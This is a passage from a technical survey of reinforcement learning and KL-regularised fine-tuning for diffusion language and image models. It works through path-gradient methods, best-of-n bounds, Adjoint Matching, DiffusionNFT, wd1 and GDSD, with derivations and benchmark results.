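An experiment with a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, gives the idea some support outside language. The policy starts as a random network and learns to make the robot follow recorded human movements, including dancing, running and fighting. The baseline is FPO++, an improved version of FPO. DiPOD adds one self-distillation stage at the beginning, which takes about a minute and a half of a four-hour run. With this stage, rewards rose faster and the robot kept up the movement for longer on all six movements. This shows that starting with a small gap can help, but the experiment does not test whether repeated self-distillation keeps the gap small.

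### Rewards that a program can check

The language experiments with d1, ESPO, SPG and DiPOD use rewards from puzzles, mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. Bie and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with improving both reasoning and instruction following in LLaDA2.1. On IFEval, where a program can also check whether instructions were followed, the 100-billion-parameter model scored 83.55 in its slower, higher-quality mode, up from 82.62 for LLaDA2.0. LLaDA2.1 also learned to edit its own tokens, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

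Human preferences would be a harder test than Sudoku. A correct Sudoku solution is correct however far the policy has drifted, so an inaccurate KL penalty does little damage as long as accuracy keeps rising. With a reward model trained on human preferences, the KL penalty is needed to prevent over-optimisation, and a penalty computed from the ELBO could underestimate how far the policy has drifted.

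In safety training, making dangerous instructions less likely is the goal itself, whereas making wrong answers to a puzzle less likely is a way to get more right ones. Lowering the ELBO doesn't guarantee that the likelihood falls, because the ELBO is only a lower bound. For common kinds of bad output, developers can count how often the model produces them without computing any likelihoods. Counting is impractical for an output that appears once in ten million samples, and a lower bound can't show that the output has become rarer.

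## Reinforcement learning on the denoising path

Reinforcement learning needs a bound on the likelihood only if it treats the whole output as one action. It can instead treat each denoising step as an action. The training program records every partly filled text during a rollout, and one forward pass gives the probability of each step. If $z_0$ is the blank text and $z_T$ the finished output y, the path τ has probability

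$$\pi(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, x)$$

A program can compute all T factors, even though the probability of y, a sum over every path that ends in y, remains intractable.

### An unbiased gradient without the output's likelihood

The reward depends only on the finished output, so its average over outputs equals its average over paths. Raajesh, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models*, use this to derive the policy gradient:

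$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[r(y)\big] = \nabla \sum_{\tau} \pi(\tau)\, r(y_\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[r(y_\tau) \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi(z_t \mid z_{t-1})\Big]$$

The last step holds because the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π. Averaging the bracketed expression over sampled rollouts therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected reward.

The path gradient differs from the ELBO in how it weights the orders in which a text can be filled in. Suppose the network writes the two-token text AB with probability 0.4 when it fills A first and 0.1 when it fills B first, so 80% of the rollouts that end in AB filled A first. The path gradient then gives the two orders weights of 0.8 and 0.2, while the ELBO weights them equally.

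In the earlier example of a bad answer, an update changed these probabilities to 0.5 and 0.01. The ELBO fell, although AB had become slightly more likely. The path ratios are 1.25 and 0.1, and their average over the recorded rollouts is 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.02. This equals the ratio of the true probabilities, 0.255 to 0.25, so before clipping, an objective built on path ratios correctly penalizes the update.

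The disadvantages are noise and computation. Two rollouts with the same output and reward can give different gradients because they took different paths, so the estimate varies at least as much as one based on the exact likelihood. Each step also needs its own forward pass. Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026) put the typical number of steps at 100 to 1,000 in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*.

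### From image diffusion to flow models

The approach comes from image generation, where *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). In its models, the network predicts the mean of the next, slightly cleaner image, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size. The log-probability of a step is then a negative multiple of the squared distance from the mean, plus a constant.

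Black and colleagues compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression, which trains a model on its own outputs and gives more weight to those with high rewards. They point out that the usual theoretical justification for reward-weighted regression fails here, because the method uses the ordinary denoising loss, which comes from a bound on the likelihood. DDPO did better, even when reward-weighted regression was run for several rounds. The rewards included the size of the compressed image file and an aesthetic rating from a predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings.

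DPOK, developed at the same time, added a KL penalty to a similar policy gradient. It used a single reward model based on human preferences and mostly trained a separate model for each prompt, while DDPO trained on up to 398 prompts at once. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many later methods that treat denoising steps as actions, including some for robotics and chemistry.

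Flow-matching models don't fit this scheme directly. Their network predicts a velocity, and the sampler follows it from random noise to an image without adding more noise. Each step therefore has only one possible result, so training has no step probability to raise or lower. The model also can't explore different continuations from the same intermediate image.

*Flow-GRPO* (2025) therefore makes the sampler random. It adds noise at each step and adjusts the direction of movement to keep the distribution of images at every noise level the same. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026), which applies the method to speech synthesis, gives the update as a mean plus Gaussian noise, so the step probabilities have the same form as in DDPO. The random sampler matches the original exactly only in the limit of infinitely small steps, and *Flow-GRPO* trains with 10 steps to save time.

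Some later methods use less randomness. *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026), which cleans up noisy speech, randomises only a window of early steps and leaves the rest deterministic. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) avoids the conversion and trains with a contrastive objective.

### Which position to fill next

At each step, a text sampler decides which positions to fill and which tokens to put there. Deployed samplers usually choose the positions where the network is most confident, whereas the ELBO assumes a random order. *Consolidating Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) notes a similar inconsistency in the models, which train on randomly masked text but usually perform best when they generate block by block from left to right. The order can greatly affect accuracy. Raajesh and colleagues report that LLaDA solves 77.2% of GSM8K problems when it fills blocks of 32 tokens in turn,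 but only 23.9% when it can fill positions anywhere in a 256-token answer.

Path methods score the steps that the sampler took, so they don't need to assume a random order. But the network's confidence also determines the order, and a hard choice of the most confident positions has no useful gradient. Kunde and colleagues therefore treat the chosen positions as fixed when they compute gradients. They argue that training still influences the order indirectly, because making a token more likely also makes the network more confident at that position.

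Raajesh and colleagues make the choice of positions random instead. The sampler draws positions one at a time, with probabilities proportional to exp(confidence/temperature), so the log-probability of a step splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi(\text{step}) = \log p(\text{positions}) + \log p(\text{tokens})$$

Both parts come from the same forward pass, and the network needs no extra parameters.

They prove with a small example that the token term alone can miss an improvement. A model writes two tokens, each a or b, and receives a reward of 1 if the first token is a. Suppose the first token is a with probability 0.9 if the model fills that position first, and 0.6 if it fills the second position first. If the network's confidence is 0.9 for both positions, each order comes up half the time, and the expected reward is 0.75. If its confidence in the second position then falls to 0.5, a sampler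 with temperature 0.5 fills that position first only 31% of the time, and the expected reward rises to 0.81. The position term gives a gradient in this direction, but the token term doesn't, because the second token doesn't affect the reward.

The experiments used LLaDA 8B Instruct. This is the accuracy with 512-token answers, in per cent:

| Benchmark | LLaDA | SPG | Token term only | Both terms |
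|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.8 | 84.5 | 84.8 | 87.1 |
| MATH500 | 34.6 | 41.8 | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| HumanEval | 37.8 | 41.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 |
| MBPP | 40.4 | 50.8 | 50.9 | 53.4 |

With only the token term, the path method did about as well as SPG, which uses bounds. Switching from bounds to paths therefore made little difference by itself, and almost all of the gain over SPG came from the position term. Random variation is unlikely to explain this gain, since final accuracy varied by at most 0.2 points across three seeds. On GSM8K with 128-token answers, the full method reached SPG's final accuracy after about 15 hours of training, while SPG took 18.

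LLaDOU, an earlier model, also learned which positions to fill, but through a separate module. It reached similar accuracy on GSM8K with about five times as much compute.

### Scoring fewer steps

The results above use approximate path probabilities, because scoring every step would take too long. The approximation, step merging, comes from a 2025 method called d2. Step merging divides the path into segments and scores all the tokens revealed in a segment as if the sampler had filled them in at once. Raajesh and colleagues divide 128 steps into 32 segments and score a random 12 of them, which takes 12 forward passes instead of 128.

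Each segment reveals about eight tokens, and the estimate does not account for how they depend on one another. In the AB example, merging both steps gives a token probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 in either order. This is the one-step estimate from d1, so step merging is a compromise between that estimate and the exact path probability.

Raajesh and colleagues bound the KL divergence between the true and merged path distributions, but the bound is too large to guarantee that the error is small. For 256 tokens, 128 steps and 32 segments, it is at least 256 × log 5, or about 412. The experiments are more encouraging, with accuracy on GSM8K with 128-token answers rising from 78.0% when they scored one segment per rollout to 81.0% with 12 and 81.3% with 16.

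TraceRL (2025) also merges steps, and it adds a second network that estimates the value of partly filled texts. In a comparison by Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) with 256-token answers, d2 scored 81.1% on GSM8K and TraceRL scored 80.3%, but on Sudoku d2 scored 76.1% and TraceRL scored 25.6%.

Kunde and colleagues keep the steps separate and score only those with the highest entropy, where the network is least certain. Steps where the network is nearly certain usually contribute little to the gradient, so omitting them should have a limited effect. The gradient estimate is still biased, because the method always omits the same kind of step. Choosing steps at random and rescaling would avoid this bias.

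### One reward for many steps

Path methods have to divide credit for a single final reward among more than a hundred decisions. This is a common objection to them, but the problem is no worse than in ordinary language-model training, because an autoregressive model makes 256 decisions to write 256 tokens, while the diffusion models above take 128 steps. Methods such as ESPO avoid dividing the credit by treating the answer as one action.

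Diffusion models also make it easier to judge a partial answer, because the network predicts every missing token at each step. Kunde and colleagues fill in all the blanks with the most likely tokens and subtract the reward for this quick completion from the reward for the final answer. If the quick completion of a half-finished Sudoku is wrong but the finished grid is right, the next step gets a positive advantage. If both are right, the advantage is zero. The subtracted reward depends only on the text before the step, so it doesn't bias the gradient even when it predicts the final reward poorly.

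CAPR, the method of Khandelwal and Gupta, assigns a separate advantage to each block. It splits a rollout in two midway through generation, and because the two share their first half, each takes about 0.75 of the usual compute. With 512-token answers, CAPR solved 92.7% of Sudoku puzzles, compared with 80.3% for a method that explores a tree of continuations. However, CAPR adjusts the network's predictions during training rollouts but not in deployment, so the model learns from paths produced by a different sampler than the one users run.

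Singh and Belilovsky (2026), in *RL Post-Training Diffusion Language Models Along Their Own Generation Paths*, treat the problem more thoroughly. Their method, PACT, gives each partly filled text z a potential h(z), the average of exp(reward/β) over the answers that the reference model would produce from there. The ideal policy changes the probability of each step by the ratio of the potentials:

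$$\pi^*(z' \mid z) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(z' \mid z)\, \frac{h(z')}{h(z)}$$

Suppose β = 1, a correct answer gets a reward of 1, and an incorrect answer gets 0. If a step raises the reference model's chance of success from 20% to 50%, the potential rises from 1.34 to 1.86, and the ideal policy takes that step 1.38 times as often as the reference model.

PACT trains a small network to estimate log h and trains the policy so that each step's log-ratio matches the change in this estimate. It makes two simplifications. The network partly learns the expected reward divided by β, which is lower than log h by Jensen's inequality, and the log-ratio covers the tokens but not the choice of positions.

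Singh and Belilovsky report that LLaDA's accuracy with 256-token answers rose by 72.6 points on Sudoku and 55.7 on Countdown, both puzzles, and by 12.0 on MATH500 and 9.9 on GSM8K, both mathematics benchmarks. PACT's average over the four tasks was 3.7 points above the next best method's, though another method did better on Countdown. As with SPG, the figures come from the checkpoints with the best test accuracy.

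### A KL penalty that limits drift

With path probabilities, training can also use a KL penalty that truly limits how far the outputs drift. The divergence between two path distributions splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\tau)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\tau \mid y)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid y)\big)\Big]$$

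The last term can't be negative, so the divergence between paths is at least as large as the divergence between outputs. An upper bound on the path divergence therefore also bounds the output divergence, a guarantee that a penalty based on the ELBO can't provide.

The penalty also preserves the optimum of ordinary preference tuning. The best path distribution is the reference distribution reweighted by exp(reward/β). All paths to the same output get the same reward, so summing their probabilities gives the reference model's output distribution with the same reweighting. At this optimum, the last term is zero.

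Away from the optimum, the penalty can be stricter than necessary. Suppose two models always write the same text, but one fills the left position first 90% of the time and the other does so 10% of the time. The divergence between their paths is 1.76 nats, even though their outputs are identical.

The guarantee also requires the penalty to include the choice of positions. Suppose the reference model's confidence is 0.90 at the first position and 0.91 at the second, and the sampler always starts with the more confident one. Training lowers the confidence at the second position to 0.89, so the sampler now starts with the first. If this raises the probability that the text begins with "a" from 0.6 to 0.9, as in the two-token example above, the outputs diverge by at least 0.226. A penalty that compares only token probabilities along the new path can still be zero, because the network's predictions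 there haven't changed. The divergence over full paths, which includes the choice of positions, is infinite because the reference model would never take this path. Choosing positions at random keeps that divergence finite. Raajesh and colleagues have all the probabilities needed for a penalty on full paths, but they train without one.

With Gaussian steps, the penalty has a simple form. If the policy and the reference model predict means $\mu$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ and the sampler adds noise with variance $s_t^2$, the path divergence is

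$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t \frac{\|\mu(z_{t-1}) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(z_{t-1})\|^2}{2 s_t^2}\right]$$

If the means differ by 0.1, a step adds 0.02 to the penalty at a noise level of 0.5, but 2 at a noise level of 0.05. The penalty therefore depends on the sampler's noise as well as on what the network has learned, and it grows without bound as the noise approaches zero. If only a window of early steps is random, a penalty on those steps does not measure any drift in the deterministic ones.

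### Reinforcement learning in DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma's second training stage combines reinforcement learning and sampler distillation in a single objective. The current model generates rollouts with a slower, more careful sampler. Training then raises the reward and, through distillation, teaches the model to reach similar quality in fewer steps. Rewards cover helpfulness, mathematics, coding and following instructions.

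Google DeepMind's description of this stage doesn't include a formula for the objective or mention a likelihood estimate, probability ratio or KL penalty, so it is unclear whether the model learns from path probabilities, a bound on the likelihood, or neither.

Path probabilities would at least be feasible to compute for this model. At each step, the sampler draws a token for every position, keeps the ones where the network is most certain and replaces the others with random tokens. The probability of a step is the product of the kept tokens' probabilities and a constant for the random ones. Scoring a path through a 256-token block would take about 12 forward passes, even though the sampler can revise tokens. As with other non-differentiable choices, the gradient would not account for the network's influence on which tokens the sampler keeps.

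The published results show that this training closely ties the model to fast sampling. Before this stage, the model often fell into repetitive loops when limited to 48 steps. Afterwards, it scored 10 points higher on a combined science and coding measure than the earlier version with its best settings, and generated nearly 20 tokens per forward pass instead of 5. Its answers also became almost half as long.

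### When the provider changes the sampler

Path training improves a network together with one particular sampler. As long as that sampler stays fixed, it makes sense to treat it as part of the policy, because a diffusion network has no output distribution until someone chooses a sampler, and users see only what the two produce together. Black and colleagues accordingly assume a fixed sampler when they define their objective. But a provider can later change the sampler by reducing the number of steps to save money.

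The available results on accuracy are fairly reassuring. Raajesh and colleagues trained with blocks of 32 tokens and then tested other block sizes. The table shows GSM8K accuracy with 256-token answers, in per cent:

| Model | Blocks of 32 | Blocks of 64 | Whole answer at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 77.2 | 78.6 | 23.9 |
| SPG | 83.9 | 84.1 | 58.8 |
| Token term only | 83.3 | 83.7 | 58.7 |
| Both terms | 85.9 | 86.3 | 63.1 |

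Doubling the block size did no harm. Removing the blocks caused a large drop in the trained model but a larger one in the untrained model, so the benefits of training carried over.

Changes in the number of steps can also be harmless. *Wan-R1* (2026), which trains a video model, uses 30 steps in training and 50 in evaluation. DiffusionGemma's accuracy improves up to 48 steps and then levels off, whereas before reinforcement learning it kept improving up to 192. Extra steps therefore bring little benefit after training, while fewer than 48 reduce accuracy. (These DiffusionGemma tests switched off the rule that ends generation early.)

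However, average accuracy is a poor measure of the risk of rare, dangerous outputs. Suppose AB is such an output and the deployed sampler always fills the left position first. AB then has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Training could reduce the probability of B after A from 0.8 to 0.01, lowering the probability of AB to 0.005. If the provider later saves a step by filling both positions at once, the sampler uses only the network's initial predictions, 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. Training may have left both unchanged, in which case AB has probability 0.1, 20 times as high as with the sampler used in training.

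A provider that changes the number of steps should therefore repeat its safety tests with the new setting. A small path divergence under the old sampler doesn't guarantee a small one under the new sampler. The provider can also measure the divergence again on new rollouts, since the inequality holds for any sampler with known step probabilities.

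## Training with samples, scores or reward gradients only

Some alignment methods need neither likelihoods nor the bounds and path probabilities that replace them. The simplest only sample outputs and rank them, so they work with any generative model. Others train on scores, the gradient of the reward, or the network's predictions for corrupted text. Most of these methods never compute the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, so developers need another way to measure how far the model has drifted.

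### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged. For each prompt, it draws n outputs from the reference model, scores them with a reward model, and returns the one with the highest score.

The drift this causes has a simple limit. Rank all possible outputs by reward and give each one its percentile u, a number between 0 and 1. Under the reference model, u is uniformly distributed. The largest of n independent draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, and its KL divergence from the uniform distribution is

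$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. An output with substantial probability covers a range of percentiles, and merging these can only lower the divergence, so the formula is an upper bound. Researchers had often quoted it as the exact divergence until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) disproved this. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, only one of them good, where the true divergence never exceeds log 2 = 0.693, however large n is. The paper also proves that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. With n = 16 and no output more likely than 1 in 100,000, the error is below 0.005. Long answers usually meet this condition, but a stock refusal may be too likely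 to meet it.

The same ranking argument gives a limit on how often the chosen output can beat a fresh draw from the reference model:

| n | Largest possible KL divergence | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

None of this depends on how the model generates its outputs. Beirami and colleagues assume finitely many possible outputs, but they note that later work by Mroueh extends the bound to continuous outputs, such as images from diffusion models. The bound limits drift from the reference model run with the same sampler.

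Best-of-n can also make any single output at most n times as likely as it was under the reference model, because an output can be selected only if it is among the n draws. With n = 16, an output with a one in ten million chance under the reference model has at most a 16 in ten million chance of being selected, even if the reward model badly overrates it. Best-of-n does not exactly reach the KL-regularised optimum, but Beirami and colleagues cite a later proof that its trade-off between reward and KL divergence is asymptotically optimal.

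### Training on selected outputs

Best-of-16 takes 16 times the computation for every answer, so developers often train the model to imitate the selected answers, as Meta did for Llama 2. A diffusion model can do this with its ordinary loss, by learning to restore damaged copies of the selected outputs. If the imitation were perfect, the bound would also apply to the trained model, and three rounds of best-of-16 with the same reward would amount to best-of-4,096, with a bound of 7.32 nats. In practice, imitation is imperfect and training may change the model's behaviour on other prompts, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold for the trained model.

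Reward-weighted fine-tuning keeps every output and multiplies each output's loss by a weight. With weights of exp(reward/β), the target is exactly the KL-regularised optimum, which a network with unlimited data and capacity would reach. All the weights are positive, so training never has to lower an output's ELBO.

Both methods can only amplify what the model already does. Ma and colleagues point out that selection works only if good outputs are already likely enough. If one output in 10,000 is correct, a batch of 16 contains a correct one about 0.16% of the time. Neither method gives the model a signal about what to avoid, which matters a great deal for diffusion models.

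### How a reward changes the score

For continuous data such as images, training can work with the score instead. The KL-regularised optimum for a clean image $x_0$ has log-probability log π_ref($x_0$) + r($x_0$)/β − log Z. As with any score, the constant Z drops out:

$$\nabla \log \pi^*(x_0) = \nabla \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(x_0) + \tfrac{1}{\beta} \nabla r(x_0)$$

This would be enough if a diffusion model needed scores only for clean images, but it needs them at every noise level. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derived the correct term. The probability of a noisy image $x_t$ is an integral over all the clean images it could have come from. Weighting each clean image by exp(r/β) and applying Bayes' rule gives

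$$\nabla \log \pi^*_t(x_t) = \nabla \log \pi_{\text{ref},t}(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\beta} \mid x_t\big]$$

The expectation is over the clean images that the reference model could generate from $x_t$. It is the continuous counterpart of the potential in PACT, and it is intractable because computing it requires averaging over all of those images.

The reward's gradient at the noisy image can approximate the correct term, but the approximation is poor at some noisy values. Suppose a one-pixel image is −1 or +1 with equal probability, the reward is (x + 1)/2, β is 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. At a noisy value of 0, the correct term is 0.46 and the reward's gradient is 0.5, so the approximation works well. At a noisy value of 2, the clean pixel is almost certainly +1, so the correct term falls to 0.02. The reward's gradient is still 0.5, which pushes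 the pixel too far. In practice, the reward model may also give meaningless values on noisy images because it was trained on clean ones.

Lu and colleagues show that earlier guidance methods share this kind of error. They instead train a second network on groups of noisy samples to predict which ones will have the highest rewards once the noise is removed. Training only compares samples within a group, so it doesn't require the normalising constant. With unlimited data and capacity, the network's gradient is the correct guidance term, and guided sampling produces the KL-regularised optimum.

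### Adjoint Matching

*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) builds the reward into the image model itself, so no guidance network is needed. It treats generation as a steering problem in which the tuned model can add a push u to the reference model's movement at each moment. The model incurs a penalty of ½‖u‖² for each push and receives the reward for the finished image. The total penalty equals the KL divergence between the tuned and original paths from the same starting noise, so the method again maximises reward with a KL penalty.

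The starting noise causes a bias. Suppose two starting points are equally likely, and the first leads to a good image 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. A good image has a reward of 1 and a bad one 0. Half of all outputs are good, so at β = 1 the KL-regularised optimum should raise their share to 73%. But tuning changes only what happens after the start, so it cannot make the first starting point more common. It raises the share of good images to 96% from the first starting point and 23% from the second, for an average of 60%. With a noise-free sampler, the start completely determines the image, and the best policy under the penalty is to change nothing.

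The solution is a memoryless noise schedule, which adds so much noise early on that the finished image is independent of the starting noise. For the simplest flow-matching models, with time t running from 0 (noise) to 1 (image), the variance of the added noise per unit of time is 2(1 − t)/t, which falls from infinity at the beginning to zero at the end. In the example, each starting point would then lead to a good image half the time, and tuning would raise that rate to 73% for both.

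Each training round has four steps:

1. The current model generates images with memoryless noise, and the program stores the paths.
2. The program computes the gradient of the reward at each finished image.
3. It carries this gradient back through the path, using the reference model's derivatives, to estimate how a small change at each step would have affected the reward.
4. The network learns, by least squares, to change the reference model's velocity by the corresponding amount.

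The third step leaves out terms that depend on how the tuned model has changed, which reduces computation. These terms average to zero at the optimum, so leaving them out doesn't change the optimum. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) makes clear that, away from the optimum, the result is generally not the true gradient.

If training reaches the optimum, the images follow the KL-regularised distribution even with other samplers, including noise-free ones. This is a stronger guarantee than path training offers when a provider changes the sampler. The method requires a reward with a useful gradient with respect to every pixel, which rules out pass/fail checkers and human ratings without a reward model. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues warn that reward models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and training that follows their gradients can easily produce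 such examples.

Adjoint Matching also comes with a replacement for the missing log-ratio. With memoryless noise, the path divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^1 \frac{\|v(x_t,t) - v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\|^2}{\eta_t}\, dt\right], \qquad \eta_t = \frac{1-t}{t}$$

where v and v_ref are the two models' velocities. A program can estimate it by running both networks along sampled paths. The result bounds the divergence between the images from above, but only for the memoryless sampler. If training stops short of the optimum, the noise-free sampler that users run may have drifted further.

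### DiffusionNFT

*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) needs only finished images and their rewards, so it also does without the reward's gradient. The images can come from any sampler.

The program draws a group of images for each prompt (24 in the experiments) and converts each reward into a number r between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average image. It treats r as the probability that the image is good. This splits the old model's distribution into a positive part, proportional to rπ_old, and a negative part, proportional to (1 − r)π_old. Each part has its own ideal velocity at a noisy image, $v^+$ or $v^-$, and the old model's velocity is a weighted average of the two:

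$$v_{\text{old}} = \alpha\, v^+ + (1-\alpha)\, v^-$$

Here α is the probability that the noisy image came from a good image. The step from the negative velocity to the old velocity therefore points in the same direction as the step from the old velocity to the positive velocity, so bad images can also be used to find the direction of improvement.

Training uses the ordinary flow-matching loss twice, without separate networks for the two parts. If v is the network's velocity, $v_{\text{target}}$ the usual target from noising the image, and b a constant (unrelated to β), the loss is

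$$r\,\big\|v_{\text{old}} + b(v - v_{\text{old}}) - v_{\text{target}}\big\|^2 + (1-r)\,\big\|v_{\text{old}} - b(v - v_{\text{old}}) - v_{\text{target}}\big\|^2$$

For a good image, the network's change from the old velocity should help to restore the image. For a bad image, the opposite change should. With unlimited data and capacity, the minimum is at

$$v = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2\alpha}{b}\,(v^+ - v_{\text{old}})$$

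This is an improvement direction, not the KL-regularised optimum. Suppose α = 0.25, $v^+$ = 2 and $v^-$ = 0, so the old velocity is 0.5. With b = 0.5, the minimum is the positive velocity, 2. With b = 1 it is 1.25, a smaller step, and with b = 0.1 it is 8, far beyond anything in the data. Zheng and colleagues use both 1 and 0.1. Because α varies from one noisy image to the next, no constant b gives the positive distribution everywhere. Stability depends on limiting the steps, so they update the model that generates the images slowly towards the trained one. When they updated it immediately, training progressed quickly and then collapsed.

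On GenEval, which tests whether an image shows the right combination of objects, DiffusionNFT raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The 0.24 baseline overstates the gain because it was measured without classifier-free guidance, a standard sampling technique that strengthens the prompt's effect. With guidance, the original model scores 0.63. Across four rewards, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO. Without the loss on bad images, rewards collapsed almost immediately. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the same split between good and bad images to models that predict an average velocity.

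The loss has no term that keeps the model close to its original version, and each round starts from the model produced by the previous one. In a joint run on five rewards, scores also rose on three reward models not used in training, which is evidence against narrow over-optimisation. However, all three are automated and may have the same blind spots as the ones used in training.

### wd1: weights instead of ratios

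Text has no score or reward gradient to follow, so *wd1* (Tang, Dolga and colleagues, 2025) returns to reward weighting and adds negative examples. It minimises the divergence from the KL-regularised optimum to the policy. This gives a weighted log-likelihood, where an answer with advantage A has a weight proportional to exp(ψA) and ψ sets the strength of the weighting. GRPO exponentiates differences between estimated log-likelihoods, so an error of 3 in a difference changes the ratio by a factor of about 20. In wd1, the estimated log-likelihood enters the loss only once and is not exponentiated.

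Positive weights alone would reinforce every answer, including the wrong ones. If all answers to a prompt were wrong, training would raise them all equally. wd1 therefore subtracts a second set of weights, proportional to exp(−ψA):

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} (w_i^+ - w_i^-)\, \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

The weights in each set add up to 1. If two of four answers are correct and ψ = 1, each correct answer has a weight of 0.366 in one set and 0.134 in the other, which gives it a net weight of +0.231. Each wrong answer has a net weight of −0.231. If all four answers score the same, every net weight is zero. With pass/fail rewards, the net weights within a group are proportional to GRPO's advantages, so in this common case wd1 is close to plain REINFORCE.

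The theory covers only the positive half. With the ELBO as the estimate and unlimited capacity, that half leads to the KL-regularised optimum. The full loss has no such optimum, because it keeps improving as the log-likelihood of a wrong answer falls towards minus infinity. The experiments depart further from the theory. They use d1's one-pass estimate instead of the ELBO, and they drop the reference model. These are accuracies with 256-token answers, in per cent:

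| Benchmark | LLaDA | d1 | wd1, positive weights only | wd1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 6.7 | 17.6 | 6.7 | 76.4 |
| Countdown | 19.5 | 25.8 | 13.7 | 51.2 |
| GSM8K | 76.7 | 78.2 | 65.7 | 80.8 |
| MATH500 | 32.4 | 34.4 | 29.4 | 34.4 |

The half of the method with a guaranteed optimum made the model worse on three of the four benchmarks. This is the clearest evidence here that a correct optimum is a poor predictor of what training achieves in practice. However, that test stopped at 5,000 steps, when the full method had reached only 25.2% on Sudoku. The full method needed 12,500 steps to reach 76.4%. An extension, wd1++, also trains on the complete answers that the network predicts at intermediate denoising steps. It reached 84.5% on GSM8K and 44.2% on MATH500 with 20 training steps.

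### GDSD: a teacher shifted by the reward

*GDSD* (guided denoiser self-distillation) trains the network's predictions for damaged text directly. Take an answer y and a copy z with some tokens blanked out. If answers came from the KL-regularised optimum, the ideal prediction for the blanks would be

$$\log p^*(y \mid z) = \log p_{\text{old}}(y \mid z) + \psi A(y) - \log Z(z)$$

This teacher is the old network's prediction shifted by the advantage. The constant log Z(z) is the log of an expected exponentiated reward, like the extra term in the score. The first two terms on the right are easy to compute, since the old network gives a log-probability for every blank in one forward pass and the advantage comes from the reward. Training then minimises the squared difference between the new network's log-probability and the teacher's.

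Only Z(z) is out of reach, because it sums over every possible way to fill the blanks. *GDSD* removes it by centring. At each blank, it subtracts the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary. Z(z) is the same for every filling, so it is part of the average and cancels. What remains is

$$\Big(\log \bar p_\theta(y \mid z) - \log \bar p_{\text{old}}(y \mid z) - \psi A(y)\Big)^2$$

where the bars stand for centred values. Suppose there is one blank and two possible tokens, the old network gives each a probability of 0.5, and their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. With ψ = 1, the teacher's probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269, and log Z is 0.120. The teacher's log-probabilities are −0.313 and −1.313, with an average of −0.813. Centring turns them into +0.5 and −0.5, which are the advantages themselves, so the program can compute the target without knowing Z.

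A simpler version leaves Z out. This is harmless for logits, the raw outputs that a softmax converts into probabilities, because adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the probabilities, though their overall level can drift during training. Normalised log-probabilities can't all shift by a constant, because the probabilities must sum to 1, so leaving Z out changes the best fit. In the example, it would be 0.714 instead of 0.731.

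In each round, GDSD aims to lower the log-probability of bad answers by a set amount, whereas wd1 has no finite target for them. *GDSD* also shows that measuring the distance from the teacher by KL divergence instead of squared difference gives wd1's positive weights.

The proof of this guarantee assumes that the teacher's predictions for different blanks are independent, but a reward for the whole answer makes them depend on each other, as the pronoun and verb do in "she sells" and "they sell". A network that predicts each blank separately can't express this dependence, so in general it can match the teacher exactly only when one blank is left.

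The results are still strong. The table gives average accuracy over three output lengths, in per cent:

| Model and benchmark | wd1 | ESPO | GDSD, Z left out | GDSD, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, Sudoku | 33.0 | 71.8 | 81.3 | 91.4 |
| Dream, Countdown | 36.3 | 66.8 | 67.5 | 83.5 |
| LLaDA, Sudoku | 53.9 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 91.0 |
| LLaDA, Countdown | 48.3 | 81.0 | 83.1 | 80.4 |
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 80.1 | 82.4 | 85.4 | 84.0 |
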